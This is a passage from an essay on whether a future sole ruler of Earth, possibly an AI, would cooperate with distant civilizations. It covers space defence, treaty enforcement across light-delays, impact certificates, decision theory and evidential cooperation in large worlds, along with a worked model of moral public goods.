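A projectile moving at 90 percent of the speed of light can steer towards its target, but light from the launch would arrive more than 250,000 years before it. The defender could make it miss with a small push instead of destroying it. An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. If this is right, a prepared defender can hold a galaxy with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to take it. This advantage grows with distance. Between neighbouring stars the delays are a matter of years, so a border within a galaxy would be harder to defend than one between galaxies.

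Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence wins in space. Their confidence surprises him, though he does not claim expertise in the physics. One commenter on his talk puts the chance that defence wins at perhaps 80 percent. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* takes the opposite view. It notes that countries took thousands of years to build and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour, and it expects destructive power to keep this advantage at the limits of technology. Its examples include self-replicating probes that hunt down life across a galaxy and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A commenter replies that mature civilizations would keep backups and police their own territory, and the author answers that there may be no defence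 against vacuum decay.

Vacuum decay would be useless for conquering territory, because it would leave nothing to own and would eventually reach whoever started it, but an attacker could still threaten to trigger it as extortion. The arguments for defence therefore seem stronger against an attacker that wants a ruler's resources than against one willing to destroy them.

Fear could also cause a war that neither side expects to profit from. Korhonen considers a civilization that attacks a rival before the rival can become dangerous. The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no intervention by a third civilization. If it is 95 percent confident of each condition, its chance of suffering an attack in return is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19 percent. At 90 percent confidence,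 the chance is 34 percent. Korhonen compares this with nuclear strategy, where the prospect of losing ten cities is supposed to deter the United States and Russia.

This gives an attacker that only wants safety a good reason to hesitate. Korhonen is less convincing about attackers that want resources. He argues that a starfaring civilization would have plenty of room and would use fewer resources by cooperating, and he doubts that civilizations which strip-mine everything in their path exist in our galaxy. But a ruler's most likely neighbours are expanding civilizations, and those with linear values always want more room.

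Third parties make the decision even more uncertain. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines sixteen treatments of whether to strike a newly found civilization, and ten assume that all the players are known. Dam drops this assumption. In one example, a civilization has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. If nobody else is around, striking first gives it an expected survival of 2.63 periods out of three, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen civilization might punish the strike, or help a victim that had shown restraint. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen civilization acts is at most 44.5 percent. If the example has two hundred later periods instead of two, that limit falls to 3.9 percent.

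Dam's result undermines any confident argument for striking first, but it doesn't establish that peace is safer. The result applies to cooperation too, unless we know the neighbour completely and assume that no unseen civilization would offer help. The late date of contact matters more for a ruler from Earth, who would have had hundreds of millions of years to disperse and arm by then. If defence does have the advantage, that ruler will probably be secure and have little need for a deal.

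### Checking and enforcing promises

Korhonen thinks that little short of a physical visit could verify what a distant civilization says, and that agreements to end a war would be nearly impossible to monitor. Telescopes might be able to verify more than he thinks. An array about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could, in principle, make out a region one kilometre across in Andromeda, which would be enough to confirm that somebody had built a giant cube. But many of the values a ruler might neglect concern whether minds are happy or suffering, and a telescope could not show this for minds inside a computer. A civilization that scatters and hides its infrastructure to protect it from lasers also makes it harder for others to check whether it is keeping its promises.

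It may also be unclear who has made the promise. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that the colonies of one species would grow into separate civilizations, since no "interstellar Napoleon" could control colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime. Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* finds that if a civilization expands faster than about 26 percent of the speed of light, signals from most of the space it eventually occupies can never reach the home galaxy. A ruler could therefore make a promise and never learn that distant settlements had broken it. A sole ruler, particularly an AI, may have an advantage here because it could send out copies of itself with the same values and commitments. But those copies would have to leave already committed to honouring deals that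 the ruler had not yet made.

Retaliation can enforce a deal even across long delays. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the two sides are a million light years apart and spend a billion years building the hybrid good at a steady rate. If the ruler secretly switches to its own good, it collects value at a rate of 190 instead of 180 until its neighbour notices, a million years later, and stops cooperating. After that it collects only 100. The ruler gains from cheating only if about 1.1 million years or less remain, when there is little cooperation left to lose. But if both sides know when the resources will run out, each has a reason to stop cooperating slightly before the other does, and in theory the whole arrangement can unravel backwards from the end.

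It would be more secure for both sides to have the agreement carried out by machines that cannot break it. Forethought hopes for unbreakable contracts between parties in one advanced society, but such contracts are harder to make across a border. The neighbour would have to inspect the ruler's machines, know that the ruler had not replaced them afterwards, and trust that no stronger force could switch them off. Each side could station inspectors permanently in the other's territory, but they would also be well placed to spy on or sabotage it. For these reasons, agreements about borders and visible construction seem much easier to enforce than promises about how a ruler treats the minds under its control.

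### Resources spent before contact

Delay causes another problem that no contract can solve. By the time the parties meet, the ruler may have put most of its territory to uses that it can't reverse. Suppose each side in the example has already used 90 of its 100 units on its own goods. Only 20 units remain between them, and putting these into the better hybrid good gives each side 90 + 18 = 108. Each side's gain from trade has fallen from 80 to 8.

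A far-sighted ruler might keep some resources in reserve. If it puts the chance of meeting such a neighbour at 50 percent, and expects the neighbour to keep a reserve too, each unit saved is worth 1.8 if they meet and 1 if they do not, or 1.4 on average. Waiting is then worthwhile if it wastes less than about 29 percent of the resources. An impatient ruler, or one that wants nothing its neighbour could add, would use everything immediately.

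Each side does best by making the same choice as the other, whether that is to spend or to wait. If one side has spent 90 units and the other nothing, the Nash solution gives 140 to the side that spent and about 104 to the side that waited, which would have got 108 by spending too. Because the two have not yet met, neither can ask what the other intends.

### Acting now for a later payment

*Acausal Now* proposes a way to trade before contact using impact certificates. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a good deed, which its holder hopes to sell later to someone who values the deed. People on Earth could build giant cubes and sell certificates for them to investors, who would expect to resell the certificates to aliens after contact. The price would reflect the chance that aliens exist, like cubes and are willing to pay. If humanity meets many civilizations, only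 one has to buy. Builders could also bet that aliens will not like cubes, to recover their costs if the cubes prove worthless.

King suggests that certificates for making AI safer could appeal to many kinds of aliens, because a rogue AI from Earth might threaten them too. Some might also pay for preserving historical sites and art, or for reducing suffering. The last case is the most relevant to a sole ruler. If the ruler expected a future neighbour to reward it for having prevented suffering, it would have a selfish reason to prevent it long before the two met.

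The delay makes such a payment very hard to justify as an investment. At 1 percent interest, a dollar spent now would have to return a sum with more than 4,300 digits to break even after a million years. King points out that investors could profit much sooner by selling their certificates to alien enthusiasts, but somebody must hold them when the aliens arrive, or everyone must believe that somebody will. Only a ruler that barely discounts the future would act for the payment itself.

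It is also hard to see why the aliens would pay. The cubes will have been built by the time they arrive, and refusing to pay would not undo that. King accepts that the aliens might dismiss the certificates as silly, and compares the builder's task to working out a credit score. When a commenter questions what enforces such bargains, he answers that it depends on whether agents can predict each other's honesty. A civilization that hopes to meet others later might pay to protect its reputation. Without that motive, the ruler has to predict, before any communication, that the aliens will reward those who correctly expected them to.

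## How agents who never meet could cooperate

A ruler that hopes for payment from aliens must wait for them to arrive and then rely on them to pay. Acausal cooperation would avoid both problems, because neither side sends the other anything. The idea comes from a puzzle about two people who reason alike.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a woman and her psychological twin who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

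| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | She gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| **She defects** | She gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory, she compares what each action would cause, and nothing she does can affect her twin's choice. Defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whether her twin cooperates or defects, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

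Under evidential decision theory, she picks the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Learning that she had cooperated would be strong evidence that her twin had too, in which case she gets $1,000,000. Defecting would likewise be evidence that her twin had defected, which would leave her with $1,000, so she cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory. Under this theory, she treats her decision as the output of a procedure that both twins are running, and asks which output would be best. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the procedure leads to cooperation in one room, it does so in the other, so she again cooperates.

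Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion in some people's arteries both causes cancer and makes them love smoking. A person who starts to smoke learns that she probably has the lesion, so simple evidential reasoning tells her to refrain, even though refraining can't remove it. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion does not run or imitate her reasoning. But functional decision theory requires her to ask what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an answer that it does not give, which is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of how to answer such questions, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that the theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

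Neither argument for cooperating requires a perfect twin. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a twin who makes the same choice only 80 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then be worth $800,000 on average and defecting $201,000. Because cooperating costs her $1,000 and her twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her, she should cooperate if doing so raises the chance that her twin cooperates by more than 0.1 percentage points.

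### Hofstadter's superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes trying a version of this on twenty friends. Each chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

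Hofstadter thought his friends should cooperate. If reasoning alone determines the right choice, everyone who reasons well will make the same one, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each of them does better if everyone cooperates. He calls reasoners superrational if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on this, and so on.

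Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to his argument. One tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result suggests that intelligent people don't automatically reason alike about such problems, although Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed the players' rationality more.

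There is some evidence that people have a weak intuition of this kind. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which 97 percent of participants defected when told that the other player had defected, 84 percent when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when told nothing. If participants had considered only what their choice would cause, they should not have cooperated more when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew it, whichever it was. Superrational reasoning would explain the pattern, since your own choice is little evidence about the other player's once you know what they did. The usual explanation is that the participants were irrational.

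### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, who are relatively few, often reason differently, and can usually reward or punish one another directly. He thinks it could matter a great deal across a large enough universe. His argument can be reduced to four premises:

1. The universe is so large that it contains a vast number of agents whom we can never contact.
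2. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as we do, although they want different things.
3. Our choice whether to help other value systems is therefore evidence about whether those agents will help ours.
4. We care about what happens where they live.

If all four premises are true, promoting the values of distant agents gives us reason to expect that more of them are promoting ours. The third is the most disputed, because agents who want different things may also reason differently. Oesterheld adds that for the trade to be practical, the cooperators must be able to work out roughly what others value, have some power to provide it, and all be better off if they all cooperate. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and many people now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

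In one of his examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering is left. It can either achieve 1 more unit of value by its own standards or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units by the standards of others. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world full of it, much of it drawn from wars and loneliness. This agent could relieve much of the suffering with little loss to the art. If both follow the rule of helping other values whenever the gain to those values is much larger than the loss to their own, each ends up much better off by its own standards.

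Oesterheld also gives a simple model in which *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce either *a* units of value for itself or *b* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. If all of them help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from each of the *n* decisions, so it expects to receive *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*. Helping is better whenever *kb* is greater than *a*. The size of the group cancels out, and an agent need not get anything from those it helps, since others may help it instead. Oesterheld says the assumption of perfect agreement is unrealistic, but argues that a vast number of weak correlations can have a similar effect.

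The argument also removes the problem of enforcing promises, which makes trade across a border difficult. An agent that only pretends to help should expect similar agents to pretend too, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. However, nobody can ever confirm that any help was given.

### One set of goals for every cooperator

In practice, distant agents face very different decisions, and it isn't obvious what counts as making the same choice. Oesterheld's solution is for all of them to adopt the same goal. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. If the cooperators' utility functions are *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *u*<sub>*n*</sub>, each cooperator should do whatever most increases

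λ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>*n*</sub>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>

in its own part of the universe, where the λs are weights that they all share.

The reason for using a sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the cooperators and the compromise all rank gambles by expected utility, and the compromise ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does. Then the compromise's utility function must be a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions. The theorem does not determine the weights, and it even allows an agent to put all the weight on its own values.

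Oesterheld argues that agents waste some of the gains from cooperation when they favour their own values. Suppose two agents each face a hundred choices between 10 units for their own values and 11 for the other's. If each counts its own values 20 percent more heavily, both always choose the 10 and end up with 1,000. If both weigh the two value systems equally, each ends up with 1,100. Oesterheld is only moderately confident that this holds in general and has no formal proof.

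Equal weights are hard to define. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 does not change how the agent behaves alone, but it gives the agent a hundred times as much influence on the sum. One could rescale every function to run from 0 to 1, but a millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes equal weight on that scale would probably end up worse off than with no deal. A sole ruler whose partners controlled much less would be in the same position. Oesterheld therefore suggests weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes. This still requires comparing one agent's gains with another's, and he gives an example in which no weights reliably benefit everyone.

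Once the weights are settled, the arrangement needs little coordination. If an agent's values add up the value of what happens in each region, as total utilitarianism does, others can promote those values locally without knowing what anyone else is doing. This doesn't work for an agent who wants a proof of some theorem to exist somewhere but places no value on a second one.

It also makes ECL less fragile than some other games that depend on everyone reasoning alike. Hofstadter describes one in which twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody pushes a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100 for certain, and the rest then get nothing. A slight doubt about one player can lead everyone to push. In ECL, an agent that refuses to help reduces the total benefit but does not cancel the help others give.

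### Whether the universe is large enough

ECL can involve agents anywhere, including in regions so distant that we will never see their light. It could therefore work even if we have no neighbours within reach, but only if the universe is large enough to make other agents likely somewhere.

The simplest possibility is that space is infinite. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called this the simplest and most popular cosmological model. If space is infinite and conditions elsewhere are broadly like those here, anything with some minimum chance of happening in each region will happen infinitely often, so other civilizations would exist however unlikely life is to begin on any one planet.

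Other theories could lead to the same conclusion. The universe might go through endless cycles of expansion and collapse, with different civilizations in each. Under eternal inflation, there are many universes with different particles and physical constants. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches. Between 10 and 50 percent of physicists in small polls agreed with this interpretation. ECL needs only one of these theories to be true, so doubts about a particular one weaken the case for ECL only somewhat.

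The case is still far from certain. Physicists can't observe regions whose light has never reached us, so the evidence is indirect, and the popularity of a model is weak support for it. If space is finite and the origin of life is as uncertain as Sandberg and his co-authors argue, even a universe a trillion times as large as the part we see might contain nobody else. If space is infinite, the total amount of value may already be infinite, in which case it is unclear how any action could increase it. Oesterheld expects a solution to preserve most ordinary conclusions, but does not provide one.

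He adds that even a 50 percent chance that other civilizations exist may justify acting as if they do, because our choices matter more if many similar agents make the same ones. Like Cook's results on neighbours, this argument holds for someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing, but not necessarily for someone who wants to maximize average wellbeing.

### Cooperation through prediction

"Acausal trade" often refers to any cooperation without contact, but Oesterheld distinguishes ECL from trade based on prediction. In ECL, an agent's own decision is evidence about what others will decide because they reason in a similar way. In prediction-based trade, each party models the other and acts on its prediction. For example, it might help only if it predicts that the other will help in return. The two need not be alike if each can predict the other well enough.

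These predictions can be circular. To predict whether you will help me, I have to predict what you predict about me, which depends on my prediction of you. Oesterheld cites work showing that computer programs that know each other's code can sometimes avoid this problem and cooperate. People can't read an alien's code, so writers usually discuss this kind of trade as one between superintelligent AIs rather than people. Oesterheld regards evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as the special case in which the agents are similar enough not to need such detailed models of each other, and thinks humans could begin to practise it.

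Richard Ngo's *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* describes how a civilization might predict the behavior of others it will never meet. A civilization that already controls many galaxies would develop a science of how civilizations form and what they come to value, which Ngo calls psychohistory. At first it would have only its own history to study. It could test its theories by simulating other civilizations and observing any aliens it met. It would then group the possible civilizations by their values and willingness to trade, since there would be too many to consider one at a time.

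A civilization would next work out what these groups would agree to if they could negotiate. There may be only a few attractive rules for dividing the gains, such as the Nash bargaining solution. The civilization could follow each rule in proportion to how many others it expects to prefer that rule. If this is too hard to calculate, it could look for particular deals instead. In Ngo's example, one kind of civilization cares most about happiness and keeps many people in virtual realities that they believe are real. Another cares most about truth, and many of its people live unhappy, ascetic lives. Each could give some weight to the other's concern without sacrificing much of its own.

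Such a deal requires both sides to reach similar conclusions about which civilizations exist and what they want. Ngo hopes that a few simple principles explain most of the differences between civilizations, and that many will try to make themselves predictable. This seems very optimistic if values depend on the accidents of each civilization's history. Even then, some trade in broad values such as happiness, knowledge and fairness might be possible. Ngo expects the best partners to be neither very similar to us nor very different, because similar civilizations may already be doing what we want and very different ones may be too alien to trade with.

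A ruler could therefore begin ECL with rough guesses about what others value, but trade of the kind Ngo describes would probably require a much better science of civilizations.

### The causal decision theorist's objection

Causal decision theorists reject ECL for the same reason that they defect against a twin. Suppose a ruler uses ten galaxies to promote values it does not share. Distant agents may be doing a lot, a little or nothing for the ruler's own values, but the gift cannot change which. In every case, the ruler would have been ten galaxies better off by its own standards if it had kept them, so its uncertainty about which case it is in does not matter.

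On this view, generosity would be good news about the rest of the universe, but that is not a reason to be generous. Deciding not to smoke would also be good news in the lesion example, but it would not prevent cancer. The view also holds that twins who cooperate end up richer than twins who defect because each was lucky to face someone who cooperated, and that each would have got another $1,000 by defecting. Their wealth does not show that they chose rationally, because some situations reward irrational people. Someone could, for example, reward people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet.

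Many philosophers find this convincing. In Newcomb's problem, which is closely related to the twin dilemma, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with $1,000 that you can see. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 percent of professional philosophers would take both, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 percent would leave the $1,000. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. No experiment can settle the dispute, because it concerns what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

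The best reply is that the objection relies on outcomes that cannot occur, because it changes the woman's choice while holding her twin's fixed. If the two are exact copies in exactly the same situation, and their reasoning leaves nothing to chance, one cannot cooperate while the other defects, so the $1,001,000 was never available. The comparison with smoking fails because the twin works through her reasons and reaches a conclusion, which a lesion does not do. The alphabet example is also different, since it rewards people for how they decide, while the twins' payoffs depend only on what they choose.

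Causal decision theorists also have trouble endorsing their own method. Suppose an agent learns that someone will copy it tonight and that it will play against its copies tomorrow. Even on causal grounds, it should commit now to cooperating, because the copies will inherit that commitment. It seems odd that following a theory of rational choice would lead people to abandon it before they face such a problem.

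This reply seems right for exact copies, but it is less decisive for ECL. Aliens whose reasoning developed independently would not inherit a ruler's commitment, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to bind itself to cooperate with them. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, the ruler could make commitments that its successors in later branches would inherit, but those successors would probably share most of its values and have less to trade. With aliens who are only similar to the ruler, one side could also cooperate while the other defects, so the case for giving anything up depends on how closely their decisions are linked.

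A ruler who is unsure which decision theory is correct could have a reason to take ECL seriously without fully accepting it. Oesterheld cites an argument by Johannes Treutlein that in a large enough universe, evidential and other non-causal theories would dominate such a ruler's calculations, because they count the effects of so many similar decisions. But a cautious ruler might refuse to let a theory it considers unlikely determine what it does just because the stakes are larger if that theory is true.

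A ruler that accepts this reasoning would not have to wait until it met another civilization. It could act at once on its best guesses about what distant agents value, before it had used up its resources or committed them irreversibly. The argument would apply even if those agents lived billions of years ago or have yet to be born, because it depends on how they make decisions, not when.

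## Why a sole ruler might pay for goods that others value

To practise ECL as Oesterheld describes it, a ruler would have to weigh the goals of countless agents it knows little about. This would be easier if it already valued, at least slightly, something many of those agents also value. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor argue that ECL could make each unit of resources spent on such a good yield so much that even a selfish dictator would fund it heavily.

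### Consensus goods and free riders

A consensus good is something that many agents value at least a little, whoever produces it. An idiosyncratic good is something that few or no agents value besides its buyer. Forethought's main example of a consensus good is "consensium", its name for whatever best satisfies the values that people share, perhaps civilizations full of happy, flourishing people. Its example of an idiosyncratic good is "self-sims", simulations of oneself. Most goods fall in between. For example, a society that preserves your own culture appeals to more people than simulations of you do, but to fewer than a society of happy people in general.

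Paul Christiano calls consensus goods "moral public goods" and explains in *Moral public goods* why people often fail to pay for them. He imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. A dollar does a peasant about 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined, so he gives each peasant's welfare a millionth of the weight he gives his own. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only about one cent to him. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, he loses one dollar and the peasants receive a thousand, which is worth about $10 to him. All the nobles would vote for the tax, although none would give anything alone.

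Each noble would be happier still if the other 999 paid and he kept his dollar, which is the free-rider problem. A lighthouse owner can charge ships that use the harbour, but nobody can charge for the satisfaction of knowing that there is less poverty. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* credits the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefits equally from the relief of poverty whether he or someone else pays for it.

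A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that real people fit the example, which requires them to care just enough to support the tax but too little to give on their own. The range is wider than this suggests. With a thousand taxpayers, it includes anyone who thinks giving away a dollar is worth between a tenth of a cent and a dollar. With a million taxpayers, the lower limit falls to a ten-thousandth of a cent.

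The possible gains also grow with the number of people. A hybrid good could multiply everyone's value a hundredfold only if it were nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems. But suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each values self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium. If they all switch to consensium, each gives up one galaxy of self-sims and gets a million galaxies of consensium, which makes them all a thousand times better off by their own standards.

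### What the model predicts without ECL

Forethought illustrates the argument with a world of 10 billion people and $100 trillion, in which a unit of any good costs $1. Each person's utility is

*u*<sub>*i*</sub> = √*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + 0.025*y*<sub>*i*</sub> + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is spending on that person's basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is spending on that person's self-sims, and *g* is everyone's total spending on consensium. People care a lot about basics, but each extra dollar spent on them adds less than the one before. Self-sims and consensium are both linear, and a dollar of self-sims is worth 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium.

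If one person controls all the resources and has already spent *x* dollars on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to that person's utility. This falls to 0.025, the utility a dollar of self-sims adds, when *x* reaches 400. The ruler therefore spends $400 on basics, the rest of the $100 trillion on self-sims, and nothing on consensium, which would add only 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per dollar.

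If the 10 billion people share the resources equally but do not coordinate, each has $10,000 and, by the same reasoning, spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims. In total, $4 trillion goes to basics, $96 trillion to self-sims and nothing to consensium.

Suppose instead that they can agree that everyone will contribute equally. Each dollar a person contributes then produces $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 10<sup>10</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 0.05 to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so nobody buys self-sims. Another dollar of basics is also worth 0.05 once a person has spent $100 on them, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium, for a total of $99 trillion of consensium. Forethought describes the effect as a discount of 99.99999999 percent.

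This agreement raises each person's utility from 260 (20 + 240) to 505 (10 + 495). But someone who secretly kept buying self-sims while the others paid would get about 755, since one person's missing contribution would hardly affect the total. Everyone has this temptation, and if everyone gives in, they all return to 260.

Governments solve the problem by taxing people, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could replace taxation. In one of its examples, a thousand people each value consensium 1 percent as much as self-sims. A contract takes $1 from everyone who signs, but only if at least 90 percent do. Each signatory then gets consensium worth at least $9 to them. But each person would rather keep their dollar and let 900 others sign. If everyone signs with the probability that makes signing and refusing equally attractive, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.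 Requiring every signature would remove this temptation, but then one stubborn or mistaken person could stop the deal. People might even alter themselves to stop caring about the good so that they wouldn't be asked to pay.

A sole ruler has the power to collect taxes, but it already owns everything it could collect. Contracts wouldn't help either, because there is nobody else on Earth to match its spending. Each dollar it spends on consensium therefore produces only one dollar of consensium.

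### How ECL changes the ruler's choice

ECL could supply the other contributors that a sole ruler lacks. If the ruler spends a dollar on self-sims, it learns that correlated agents elsewhere probably spend on their own idiosyncratic goods too, most of which are worthless to the ruler because it does not care about simulations of strangers. If it buys consensium instead, it learns that they probably buy consensium too, which it values wherever it exists. The multiplier is the number of units of consensium that the ruler expects across the universe for each unit it buys.

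Some correlated agents may be exact copies of the ruler, or may value the same self-sims for other reasons. Their spending makes self-sims more attractive as well, so the comparison depends on a ratio:

number of correlated agents who share the consensus values ÷ number of correlated agents who share the idiosyncratic values

Call the upper number *C* and the lower number *I*, with the ruler included in both. A dollar moved to consensium is worth *C* × 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to the ruler, while a dollar left in self-sims is worth *I* × 0.025. Consensium is the better choice only if

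*C*/*I* > 0.025 ÷ (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>9</sup>

The ruler therefore switches only if the ratio exceeds 5 billion. If the ruler cares only about its own consumption, or only about simulations that it creates itself, no other agent shares its idiosyncratic values, so *I* is 1 and the ratio equals the multiplier.

Suppose the multiplier is 10 billion. Each dollar the ruler spends on consensium is then worth 0.05 to it, as in the coordinated society. The ruler spends $100 on basics and everything else on consensium. The last two rows of the table below apply this multiplier to the same model and are not Forethought's own figures.

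| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |
| Sole ruler with ECL | $100 | nothing | almost $100 trillion |
| 10 billion people with ECL, no other coordination | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

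According to the paper, even a "world dictator" gets the discount under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Without ECL, the discount depends on how many people on Earth can pay together, and a sole ruler has no partners. With ECL, the partners are in other civilizations, and their number doesn't depend on who owns what on Earth.

The incentive to free-ride also disappears if the ruler accepts the reasoning behind ECL. A noble who keeps his dollar can still expect the others to pay their tax, but a ruler that keeps its dollar should expect correlated agents to keep theirs. Likewise, a ruler that alters its values to avoid paying should expect correlated agents to do the same. A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning and buy simulations of itself.

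Consensus goods also make it easier to choose a compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that cooperators need a shared weighted sum like Oesterheld's to reach an outcome where none of them can be made better off without making another worse off. With ordinary goods, the compromise depends heavily on the weights. In Forethought's example, the weights matter much less if the cooperators far outnumber 5 billion, because all of them value consensium while each kind of self-sim matters to only one of them. The sum favors consensium unless one cooperator has more than a five-billionth of the total weight, which among a trillion cooperators would be 200 times an equal share.

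Concentrated power would still make the whole outcome depend on one agent's view of decision theory. If one person in ten accepts ECL, a world of many equal owners would put about a tenth of its resources into consensium. A ruler picked at random from that world would have a one in ten chance of giving nearly everything and would otherwise give nothing. The average contribution is the same in both cases.

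### What counts towards the multiplier

Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10<sup>30</sup>. Even if this estimate is too high by twenty orders of magnitude, the ruler in the example would still buy consensium. The estimate is so large because so many different minds are possible. The number of possible human genomes is already astronomical, people with the same genome can turn out differently, and alien and artificial minds add many more possibilities.

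Counting each of those minds fully would overstate the multiplier, because an agent counts only to the extent that the ruler's choice is evidence about its choice. If the ruler's decision to pay raises the chance that another agent pays by 1 percentage point, the ruler needs 500 billion such agents to reach a multiplier of 5 billion. The authors disagree among themselves about how closely an agent's way of making decisions is tied to its idiosyncratic values, and therefore about the size of the multiplier. If the two usually go together, most correlated agents would want the same self-sims as the ruler, and the ratio could be small even in a vast universe. A deeper question is whether choices on Earth are evidence at all about the choices of agents with different values.

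The ruler may also doubt that the other agents exist. In several of Treutlein's toy examples, the gains from cooperation shrink as an agent becomes less confident that its partner exists. For a ruler that maximizes expected value and has linear values, a one in a million chance of a multiplier of 10<sup>30</sup>, with no partners otherwise, is worth as much as a certain multiplier of 10<sup>24</sup>. That is still far more than 5 billion, but a ruler could reasonably refuse to give up everything it has for such a small chance.

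The multiplier also depends on how wealthy the correlated agents are. Forethought assumes that when one agent moves $1, correlated agents each move $1 too. But a person with $10,000 can't match a ruler that moves trillions, and it may be more natural to expect both to move the same share of their wealth. Such a person would then add only a ten-billionth as much as another ruler with $100 trillion, so a multiplier of 5 billion would require 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> such people or 5 billion such rulers.

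Finally, correlated agents count only if their spending would change with the ruler's choice. A civilization that spends everything on consensium anyway may produce much that the ruler values, but it will produce the same amount whatever the ruler does. Forethought makes a related point about societies. People need no trade to fund shared goals if their values converge completely, and they have no such goals if their values have nothing in common. The argument therefore needs many agents who value consensium but would not otherwise buy much of it. It isn't clear how to estimate their number, and Treutlein treats what agents would do without ECL as an open issue in his model.

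A large multiplier wouldn't necessarily lead the ruler to fund the most widely shared good. The ruler would consider both how much it values each good and how many agents would help pay for it. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to the nation at 0.01 per unit and consensium at 0.0001. If a tenth of the world's 10 billion people share that nationalism, a dollar for the nation is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to the nationalist when they all contribute. A dollar for consensium is worth only 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million even if everyone contributes, so the nationalist prefers to join the smaller group. A ruler could likewise favor a good that only agents much like itself would value, and funding that good might do nothing for the values the ruler neglects on Earth.

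### Rulers with other preferences

These results depend on the assumption that the ruler's values are linear. Forethought defends this assumption partly by arguing that desires that can never be fully satisfied will determine most of a very rich person's spending. It adds that people without linear values would be less willing to take risks and would trade away most of their resources to people with them. The second argument is weaker for a sole ruler, who has no one left on Earth to trade with, although the struggle to become sole ruler might favor people who take risks.

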